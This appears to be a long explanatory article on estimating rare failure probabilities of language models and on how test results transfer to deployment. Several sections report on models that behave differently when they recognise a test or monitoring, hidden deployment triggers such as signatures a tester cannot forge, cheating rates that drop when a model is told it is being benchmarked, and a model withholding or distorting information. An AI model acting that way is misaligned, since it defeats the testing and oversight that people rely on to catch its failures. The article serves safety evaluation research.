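Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It needs a score that measures how close the model comes to failing. If L₁ to L₆ are rising thresholds, and a score above L₆ means failure, then

P(failure) = P(score > L₁) × P(score > L₂, given score > L₁) × … × P(score > L₆, given score > L₅)

With thresholds chosen so that each factor is 1/10, the product is 10⁻⁶.

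The tester starts with, say, 1,000 random inputs and sets the first threshold at the score that 100 of them exceed. The tester drops the other 900 and copies the remaining 100 until there are 1,000 again. The tester then changes each copy at random many times, following the original distribution but rejecting any change that takes the score below the threshold. Once the copies have spread out over the inputs above the threshold, the tester sets the next threshold at the score that a tenth of them exceed.

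If the samples at each stage were independent, a relative error of 10% would require about 5,400 samples per stage, or 32,400 in all, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. In practice, copies resemble their originals until they have been changed many times, and each change requires running the model. With 100 changes per copy, the method would require about 3 million runs, still about 30 times fewer than plain sampling.

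Splitting fails if the score does not rise before the failure occurs. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a certain password, an input missing one character of the password may score no higher than any other. The early stages will then discard the inputs that could have led to the failure. As with importance sampling, the estimate is usually too low.

### One-token failures in small transformers

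To test such methods, researchers need events that are rare but whose true probability they can still measure. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, with each token drawn independently. The event was a particular token being the model's top prediction for the next token.

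The reference probabilities came from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution, and the 256 target tokens selected had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once. The reference probabilities are uncertain at the low end, because an event with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected to occur only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

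Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling. One makes each input token more or less likely according to its average effect on the target's score, but still samples the tokens independently. The other changes one token of the input at a time and spends more time on inputs where the target's score is high, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

The other two methods used activation extrapolation. This fits a distribution to the model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally) on random inputs, then calculates how often that distribution would produce the event, without searching for inputs that cause it. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

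The more elaborate version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part from each input with the second part from every other input, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose an event requires an unusual value in both parts, and each unusual value occurs once in 10,000 inputs. The real samples will contain six or seven of each, but probably never both in the same sample. The artificial samples will contain about 43 with both, which gives an estimated probability of 10⁻⁸. This estimate is correct if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and then it may be far too high or too low.

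Both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. Importance sampling with independent tokens did better on the smaller models, and the version that searches for combinations did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for a final test, which gave similar results. They point out that the events people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the world, and that a developer could filter out a single dangerous token.

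### How to score an estimate of one in a billion

The ranking of the methods depends on how one scores their errors. Ordinary squared error is useless here, because if the true probability is 10⁻⁶, estimates of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻²⁰ have practically the same error. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate g, it is

p/g − ln(p/g) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio of p to g, so the penalty for a tenfold error is the same however small p is. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the average of p under their beliefs. A forecaster who thinks p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷ should therefore report about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Squared error in the logarithm is not proper, because the estimate that minimizes it in this example is 10⁻⁶.

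The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no failure. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula that never gives zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting this formula requires the true probabilities, which would be unknown in a real application. They propose a family of proper losses that remain finite at zero and have an adjustable penalty for underestimates. The table below compares the losses for a true probability of 10⁻⁶. Its last column uses a setting from their experiments that penalizes over- and underestimates about equally.

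| Estimate | Itakura–Saito | Squared error in the natural logarithm | Parulekar and Liu's balanced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | 21 | 16 |
| 100 times too low | 94 | 21 | 16 |
| Zero | infinite | infinite | about 1,070 |

On Wu and Hilton's test, both kinds of importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest events when used without the adjustment. QLD never did this, but it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu added their own method, which applies multilevel splitting to the activations instead of the inputs. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered.

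With the balanced loss, the new method was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With losses that penalize underestimates heavily, QLD did better than the new method because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that it may be reasonable to prefer a method that overestimates when auditing for catastrophic risks. However, QLD's estimates are not guaranteed upper bounds, and its tendency to overestimate in three small models may not persist in a larger one.

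The method that splits the activations draws them from a distribution fitted to real ones, so it may find activations that no input would produce. Parulekar and Liu trace some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tail of this distribution.

### Harmful answers from chat models

A chat model's answer to the same query can vary from one sample to the next. Angell and colleagues estimated the query risk of 313 harmful requests for five models trained to refuse them. They first sampled 10,000 answers to each request. In these samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, compared with 1.6% when it always chose the most likely next token. For Olmo-3-7B, the shares were 17.9% and 0.3%.

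They then used importance sampling, drawing samples from a variant of each model that was more prone to fail. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate risks of around 10⁻⁴.

At that level, the comparison is uncertain. A request with a risk of 10⁻⁴ produces one harmful answer in 10,000 samples on average, and when there is only one failure, the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is more than 200 times the lower end. Angell and colleagues also left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 samples. A request with a true risk of 10⁻⁵ was therefore included only if it happened to produce a harmful answer, which made its estimated risk at least ten times too high.

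Some of their estimates are far lower, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4. Direct sampling could not confirm such a figure, and it would be too low if the estimate missed a kind of harmful answer. Of 25 harmless-looking rewrites of that request, the riskiest had an estimated risk of 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. A very low risk for one wording is therefore little evidence that the risk will be low for the next user, who may ask for the same thing in different words.

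### Moving and branching through texts

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a method from the physics of molecules to estimate how often an 8-million-weight model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. The method cuts a finished story at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and then keeps or rejects the result so that hard-to-read stories become more common. The researchers repeated this with gradually stronger preferences for extreme stories and used density ratios to combine all the samples into one estimate.

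The researchers compared the new method with plain sampling of 4.2 million stories, using about 400 million tokens for each method. The new method estimated probabilities for stories many times rarer than any that plain sampling found. Many of these stories were one syllable repeated over and over rather than sophisticated prose, yet the model gave them a high probability. When the researchers doubled the length of the runs, some estimates in the far tail changed by nearly 100%. They think these estimates are probably correct to within an order of magnitude.

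This approach has the advantage of needing only the model's completions, not its weights. But reading difficulty rises gradually, while many failures either happen or don't. For such failures, Dorman and colleagues note that one must first construct a smoother measure that rises as the failure gets closer.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting while the model is still writing. Suppose 1,000 unfinished answers each carry a weight of 1/1,000, and ten of them look likely to become harmful. The method copies these ten until there are 500 and thins the other 990 down to 500, so it explores the suspicious beginnings much more thoroughly. The 500 suspicious copies share the original 1% of the weight, and the others share the remaining 99%. The estimated probability of a harmful answer is the total weight of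 the finished answers that are harmful. This estimate is unbiased however badly the method chooses which beginnings to copy, but a bad choice makes it less accurate.

Liu and colleagues measured how often a model with 33 million weights continues a story in a toxic way. About a million plain samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. They then ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. The best version of Weighted Ensemble gave an average estimate of 1.29 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. Because the standard deviation is larger than the average estimate, a single run provides little information. Plain sampling with the same number of samples would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, so the best version was 2.16 times as efficient. Copying beginnings at random was less than a fifth as efficient as plain sampling.

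Liu and colleagues also ran the method of Angell and colleagues on this task. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, higher than plain sampling's. The test used only one prompt and one tiny model, and a rival team chose the settings, but the result suggests that the efficiency gains reported for chat models may not carry over to every task.

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Weighted Ensemble had average errors of 14% to 26% for three kinds of harmful answer with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. Plain sampling with the same 1,024 samples would have had a similar or smaller spread for the two more common kinds, and splitting helped only with the rarest.

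Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the judge changes. In another story test, Liu and colleagues loosened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Reusing the old samples, Weighted Ensemble estimated the new probability to within 15%. The importance sampling estimate was 58% too low because its proposal had concentrated on stories that counted as failures under the old definition.

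The table shows how far direct sampling has tested each method.

| Method | Smallest probability checked | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling and activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | About 10⁻⁹, for a single token | One to four layers | 65,536 model runs per estimate |
| Splitting on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | About 10⁻⁹, for a single token | The same models | Many small changes to recorded activations |
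| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | About 10⁻⁴ | Five chat models, including Llama-3.1-8B | 500 to 1,000 answers per query |
| Importance sampling and extrapolation (Reichherzer and colleagues) | A few in 100,000 | Qwen3-8B | 1,024 judged outputs per batch, plus unjudged ones |
| Rewriting finished texts (Dorman and colleagues) | About 10⁻⁶ | 8 million weights | About 400 million tokens |
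| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | About 10⁻⁵ | 33 million weights | 14,336 samples per run |

For whole answers from models of a useful size, the checks cover probabilities only down to a few in 100,000, which is about a billion times higher than the query risk of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ required in the earlier example of a billion queries a day.

### Lower bounds that need no confidence level

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, so a tester can calculate the exact probability of any particular answer. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer. Different answers are mutually exclusive, so this probability is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful answers. If a tester has found only some of them, the true probability is at least the sum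 of the probabilities of those found.

The bound holds with certainty, not just with 95% confidence, however the tester found the answers. A poor search makes the bound smaller but still valid. If the judge counts every answer with a harmful beginning as harmful, a single harmful beginning accounts for all its possible continuations.

In one experiment with Phi-4, the researchers had a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for only about a dozen complete answers. Plain sampling produced no harmful answers, so the Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful answer ran from 0 to 26%. Using their search with the same budget, the researchers proved that this probability was at least 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴. For a similar request to a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, the lower bound was 4.25 × 10⁻⁷. If users sent that request a million times, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be at least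 about 35%.

These bounds apply to one prompt and one way of sampling, in which the model samples each token from its 10 or 20 most likely options. In most of the experiments, the judge only checked for certain words, so the bounds may count some harmless answers as failures.

Finding harmful answers can refute a claim that a model is extremely safe, but it cannot put an upper bound on the risk, because the search may have missed others. Suppose harmful answers have a total probability of 1%, spread evenly over 10²⁰ different texts. A tester who finds a million of them has proved only that the risk is at least 10⁻¹⁶. In principle, adding up the probabilities of safe answers gives an upper bound, since the risk cannot exceed the remaining probability. But if each answer has a probability of around 10⁻³⁰, a million safe ones leave that bound at practically 100%.

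### Estimating a risk without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton work, hopes to estimate failure probabilities from a model's internals even when nobody can find an input that makes the model fail. Importance sampling is at least as hard as finding such an input, since it returns zero if it finds no failure. Wu and Hilton use SHA-256, a function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits, as an example where estimation is easier than search. Finding an input that gives one particular output is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random gives that output a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

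The envisioned method uses a presumption of independence, treating two quantities inside the network as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and correcting the estimate when one is found. QLD is an early and crude attempt at this.

One reason to estimate such probabilities is that a deceptive model might behave well in tests and misbehave only when it recognises that it has been deployed, perhaps from a digital signature that the testers cannot forge. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability, however small, to anything the model could encounter in deployment. A good estimator could then reveal a risk of catastrophe under this distribution without anyone producing the signature. They add that catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that the model could not meet the definition by accident on some strange input.

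Developers could also train a model to have a lower estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them. Training against an estimate from activation extrapolation could in principle lower the risk from inputs that no search has found. But training might lower the estimate without lowering the risk, for example by making two quantities depend on each other in a way that the estimator ignores.

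### Is this possible in general?

No efficient method is likely to work for every network. A network can represent any logical formula and fail exactly when the formula is true. If the formula has 1,000 yes-or-no variables, the failure probability on random inputs is either zero or at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. An estimator that was always right to within a factor of two would distinguish these cases, and so would determine whether the formula can ever be true. This is the satisfiability problem, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient method can solve every instance of it.

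In a variant of the SHA-256 example, a model fails whenever the SHA-256 output of a query equals a number stored in its weights. If someone chose the number at random, 2⁻²⁵⁶ is a sensible estimate of the failure probability for any given query. But if an attacker calculated the number from a phrase that makes up one query in 1,000, the model fails at that rate. The stored number looks equally random in both cases, so an estimator that uses only the weights and cannot invert SHA-256 must give the same estimate for both.

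Defenders of the approach can reply that an estimator could be useful without being right about every network, if its estimates were right on average over networks it cannot distinguish. That may be enough for accidental failures, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who can choose a case where the average is misleading.

A stronger reply is that trained networks are not arbitrary. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each based on examples in the training data. If training has produced a dangerous mechanism, an analysis that follows the same steps and uses the same data might find it. In the attacker's case, the training data might contain the secret phrase. It is an open question whether such an analysis exists and would be practical for a large model.

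The experiments so far give limited support. Activation extrapolation lost to importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's tests, and it did better under some of Parulekar and Liu's losses because it overestimated. Parulekar and Liu describe a more encouraging 2026 method by Wu and colleagues. It calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer without running the network on any samples, and it can be more accurate than plain sampling, including for rare events. However, it applies to simple, very wide networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, so the method may not work on a language model.

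## What can testing show when deployment differs from the tests?

The sampling methods above estimate a failure probability under one known distribution of queries. Users send queries from another distribution, which the tester usually doesn't know. A test result applies to deployment only if something limits how much the two distributions differ.

### Two transfer bounds

Let Q be the distribution in testing, P the distribution in deployment, and A the event that the model fails on a query. P(A) is the integral of the density ratio over A with respect to Q. If the ratio never exceeds r, replacing it with r cannot lower the integral, so

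P(A) ≤ r × Q(A)

A million clean tests give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate in testing. If no query is more than 1,000 times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most 3 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to 3 in a million would take a billion clean tests.

When no limit on the density ratio is known, one can use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It follows directly from the definition that

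P(A) ≤ Q(A) + TV(P, Q)

In the earlier example, chemistry made up 10% of test queries and 1% of deployment queries, so the density ratio was at most 1.1 and the total variation distance is 9%. The results are:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Failure rate in testing | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Actual failure rate in deployment | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Bound from the density ratio | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Bound from the total variation distance | 9% |

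The total variation bound is about 80,000 times the actual rate because it covers the case where the model fails on every query that accounts for the difference between testing and deployment. To support a claim of one failure in a million, the total variation distance would have to be below one in a million.

A combined bound is often more useful. Choose a limit r, and let s be the share of deployment queries that are more than r times likelier in deployment than in testing. Applying the first bound to the other queries, and assuming the worst about these, gives P(A) ≤ r × Q(A) + s. After n clean tests, the 95% upper bound is therefore about

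3r/n + s

Queries that the tests could never produce, such as the Swahili ones in the earlier example, always count towards s. If they make up 0.1% of deployment queries, the bound stays above 0.1% however many tests the model passes. A developer may have good reasons to think the model treats Swahili like English, but those reasons can't come from the test frequencies.

### A trigger that the tests rarely fire

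In the single-author preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) examines how wrong an estimate can be when a failure depends on a hidden trigger. Srivastava considers two possible models, a safe one and an unsafe one that behaves identically except on queries that fire the trigger. The trigger fires on a share ε of test queries and a share δ of deployment queries. Losses lie between 0 and 1. When the trigger fires, the unsafe model's average loss is higher than the safe model's by L, so its expected loss in deployment is higher by δL.

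Suppose ε = 10⁻⁶, δ = 0.1, L = 1, and the safe model never causes a loss. The expected loss per deployment query is then 0 for the safe model and 0.1 for the unsafe one. A tester must estimate the expected loss from m = 100,000 random test queries.

The chance that no test activates the trigger is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90%. In that case, both models produce the same record, so the tester must give the same estimate for both. An estimate below 0.05 is wrong by more than 0.05 for the unsafe model, and any other estimate is wrong by at least 0.05 for the safe one.

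Now let a fair coin decide which model is on test. Because the records coincide 90% of the time, any method of guessing the model is wrong with probability at least 45%. Each wrong guess means an error of at least 0.05, so the expected error is at least 0.45 × 0.05, or about 0.023. For at least one of the two models, the expected error must be this large. In general, it is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

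This argument is called Le Cam's two-point method. To show that a quantity is hard to estimate, one finds two possibilities that give it very different values but produce nearly the same data.

The proof is correct, and its constant can be improved from 1/4 to 1/2. The distances from any estimate to 0 and to 0.1 add up to at least 0.1, so the average error is at least 0.05 whenever the records coincide. This raises the bound to 0.045. Someone who ran no tests and always answered 0.05 would be wrong by 0.05, so 100,000 tests can reduce the worst-case error by at most about a tenth.

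The transfer bound leads to the same conclusion. The density ratio r can reach δ/ε, or 100,000, so 100,000 clean tests give an upper bound of 3r/n = 3 on the probability of failure in deployment. This bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. After three million clean tests, the bound falls to 10%. Three million is also the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of firing the trigger at least once.

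### Chosen queries and secret keys

Testers can also choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. Srivastava considers a trigger set picked by a random function, so that every new query has probability ε of firing the trigger, however cleverly the tester chose it. After m queries, the chance of having fired it is at most mε, and the bound on the expected error is

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the numbers above, this is only about 2 × 10⁻⁷, because a trigger scattered at random is on average no more common in deployment than in testing. The proof also relies on an assumption missing from the theorem, that users send far more different queries than the tester can. If all users sent the same query, the tester could try it once and know whether it is a trigger. The paper's extension to triggers that only partly change the model's behaviour also contains an error, because its full formula gives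 zero when the change is complete, which contradicts the original theorem.

Srivastava uses a trapdoor one-way function to make the trigger common in deployment but hard to find. Such a function is easy to compute, but only someone with a secret key can reverse it. Each query consists of two strings, and the trigger fires if applying the function to the second string gives the first. The deployment environment has the key and constructs every query to fire the trigger, so δ = 1. Srivastava's theorem is that no tester with realistic computing power can distinguish the safe model from the unsafe one noticeably better than guessing.

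This result assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. It also assumes that the tester can't compute the function even in the easy direction. Otherwise the tester could pick any second string, compute the first from it and fire the trigger. But if the tester can't do that, a long secret password would hide the trigger just as well. A digital signature would be better, because testers could know how the model checks signatures and still be unable to forge one. In all these cases, a sample of real deployment queries would fire the trigger immediately.

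### A probe inside the model

Srivastava's last main result concerns a probe, which reads the model's internal state and signals whether the trigger has fired. If the probe flags a share α₁ of triggered queries and correctly leaves a share α₀ of the others unflagged, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the expected deployment loss to within e, with a chance η of a larger error, the theorem requires

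18 ln(12/η) / (γ²e²)

samples from deployment and the same number from testing. For a probe that is right 90% of the time in both cases, an error of 0.01 and η = 5%, this is about 1.5 million of each.

The proof does not establish this, because its correction for the probe's mistakes is wrong. Suppose this probe is used on a model whose trigger fires on 10% of deployment queries and always causes a loss of 1, with no other losses. The expected loss is 0.1, but the paper's formula gives 0.012, even with unlimited deployment data. The proof also treats every test sample as usable for estimating the loss on triggered queries, but with ε = 10⁻⁶, only one or two of 1.5 million tests are triggered queries.

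The paper's formula for how often the trigger fires is correct, so a good probe could still give a warning on real traffic before harm occurs. That requires access to the deployment and a way to build a probe for a trigger nobody has found.

### How realistic is a hidden trigger?

Srivastava notes that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that ordinary training produces such triggers. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car is rarely tested in snow, but its owner lives in a snowy region. The developer could test it more in snow. A trigger is harder to deal with if nobody knows what it is, or if the trigger is the model's own judgement that it is no longer being tested.

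According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Whether ordinary models also behave differently during tests depends on how well they recognise tests and what they do when they recognise one.

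### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use; 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Each model's AUROC is the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

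An AUROC of 0.89 requires a total variation distance of at least about 53% between the two sets of transcripts. However, some of that difference may have nothing to do with realism. Models from every family tended to rate transcripts written by Claude as more like real use, and the writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in scores on the real transcripts.

The tests in common use may be even easier to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examined test and production transcripts from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers asked a separate copy of the model where each transcript came from. It classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. The total variation distance between test and production transcripts is at least the difference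 between these rates, or about 94%. At that distance, the total variation bound is too loose to be useful for rare failures.

These error rates also show how reliable a trigger based on recognising tests would be. Suppose a model misbehaves exactly when it takes a conversation for real use, and judges this as accurately as the detector. In the group with 98.9% recognition, it would mistake about 11 of 1,000 tests for real use, so the tests would almost certainly expose it. If tests and deployment differed only in how often the trigger fires, r would be 0.946/0.011, or about 86. Where the detector recognised every test, the data put no upper limit on r. A failure that is rare even when the trigger fires would also be much harder to find.

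A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2–26.8% of samples from two groups of such tests, compared with 0.018% of production conversations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did not often say it believed it was in a safety evaluation. These results give only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes on the activations of all six models it examined could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts.

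### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Most concern is about models that behave better when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an environment that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single environment, and the author calls them very tentative.

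Experiments on activations give similar evidence. An Anthropic system card that Ivanov quotes reports that suppressing one internal representation of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Suppressing other such representations, or random ones as a control, had much smaller effects. It is hard to be sure that the suppression affects only test recognition. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) tries to separate test recognition from the tendency to refuse requests.

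Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar real programming work. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real cases.

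A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it recognized the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for an attack may ignore it to pass the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in production, although the tests only approximately matched real cases.

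Knecht and colleagues (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour in either direction. The effect probably differs between models and tests, so no single correction factor will convert a test result into a deployment rate.

Developers who measure test recognition do not always report how it affects the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, a judge connected internal signs of test recognition to a concrete choice the model made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

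The same doubt applies to improvements from training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training reduced the rate at which the model o3 withheld or distorted relevant information from 13% to 0.4%. It cautions that some of the drop may have come from the model getting better at recognizing tests.

### Tests drawn from real use

The most direct response is to make the tests resemble deployment, which lowers both r and s. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5 models. On their three measures of test recognition, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production. This is encouraging, but it does not bound the total variation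 distance from above, because another detector might find a difference that theirs missed.

The researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the production rates. Across this and two earlier releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

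The largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and production had 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available to the model. When they compared simulations based on old and new conversations, the rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked were therefore a smaller problem for these common failures, but this is weak evidence about rare ones.

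Realistic tests do not lower the remaining factor, 3/n. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling dangerous cases more often and correcting the estimate for this, as in importance sampling. If a new model comes with new tools, the old conversations may include none of the situations that lead to the new failures, and those situations then count towards s.

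### Monitoring after release

Monitoring samples the deployment itself, so r = 1 and s = 0 for the period and users it covers. The bound is then 3/n for failures that the judge can recognise, and n can grow much faster than in the laboratory. But monitoring provides evidence only after the model has had the chance to cause harm, so it helps most with failures that are reversible or that give some warning.

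Failures observed in deployment can also improve later tests. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal deployment and built new tests from the failures it had observed. Such tests make the situations that led to those failures more common in testing, which lowers their density ratio or moves them out of s. OpenAI found that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in production.

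A model may also learn to recognise monitoring. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a risk report in which Anthropic acknowledged that its models may understand how they are monitored better than researchers believe. If a model misbehaves only where monitoring is weak, the queries there count towards s, no matter how many monitored queries show no misbehaviour.

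### Staged deployment

Staged deployment releases a model to a few users before everyone else. In the worked example with δ = 0.1, the trigger fires on one deployment query in ten, so it has a 95% chance of firing at least once in the first 29 real queries, compared with only about 10% in the 100,000 laboratory tests. In real use, δ replaces ε in the factor (1 − ε)ᵐ, so the factor falls much faster as the number of queries m grows.

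Each stage also serves as a test for the next, so r and s now compare consecutive stages. They may still be large if the first users are employees and the next are the general public. A failure that depends on a future date, or on thousands of agents interacting, has probability zero in the early stages and counts entirely towards s.

The factor 3/n limits how quickly a deployment can grow. If s = 0, guaranteeing at most a 1% chance of a failure in the next stage limits that stage to about 1/(300r) as many queries as all the failure-free ones so far. Even with r = 1, doubling the total would take about 208 stages, and their 1% limits would add up to more than 100%. Staging therefore gives no useful guarantee for the whole rollout. It does make a frequent failure more likely to appear while few people are exposed, which helps if the first occurrence is not already a catastrophe.

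## What do probabilities of a one-off AI catastrophe mean, and can they be checked?

Researchers can measure a query risk by sending a model the same query many times and counting the failures. If an AI catastrophe can happen only once, they have nothing comparable to count. People still give probabilities for it, which in 2026 ranged from well under 1% to more than 10%, though for different events and periods. What such a figure means, and whether evidence could ever show it to be wrong, depends partly on how one interprets probability.

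### Frequencies that nobody can observe

Finite frequentism defines the probability of an outcome as the actual share of cases with that outcome in some finite group, called the reference class. *Mises redux-redux* (Hájek 1996) gives fifteen arguments against this definition. Under this definition, a coin tossed only once would have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, and a coin tossed an odd number of times could never be fair. An AI catastrophe that can happen only once would likewise have a probability of 0 or 1, depending on whether it eventually happens, which doesn't help anyone who has to decide beforehand.

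Hypothetical frequentism defines an outcome's probability as the value its share of the trials would approach if the trials continued forever. According to Steeger, Hájek argues that neither this version of frequentism nor the one based on actual trials works. In an endless series, the limit depends on the order of the trials. If heads and tails alternate forever, the share of heads approaches 1/2, but the same tosses reordered as two heads, then one tail, repeated forever, give 2/3. Limiting frequencies can also violate countable additivity. If every trial in an endless series has a different outcome, each outcome has a limiting frequency of 0, so the frequencies sum to 0, but the probability that one of the outcomes occurs is 1.

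To interpret the probability of a one-off AI catastrophe as a frequency, we would have to imagine rerunning the century endlessly and decide what may vary between runs. If nothing varies and the world is deterministic, every run ends the same way. If companies, governments and model designs vary, the frequency of catastrophe depends on how often each variation occurs, which is much of what we wanted to know.

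### Propensities and credences

A propensity is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, as a loaded die tends to land on six. It can apply to a single case, so an AI catastrophe could have one. But no instrument measures propensities, and people normally infer them from repeated trials. Humphreys' paradox is another difficulty. Probability theory lets us calculate the probability that a user asked about chemistry, given that the model failed. It is odd to call this a propensity, because the failure came after the question and could not have produced it. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, mentions Gillies's reply that propensities can still obey Kolmogorov's axioms.

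A credence is a degree of belief. Someone with a 2% credence in a catastrophe is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a black ball at random from an urn where 2 of the 100 balls are black. The more usual test is whether they consider 2 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, but if the event is human extinction, nobody would be alive to collect the dollar.

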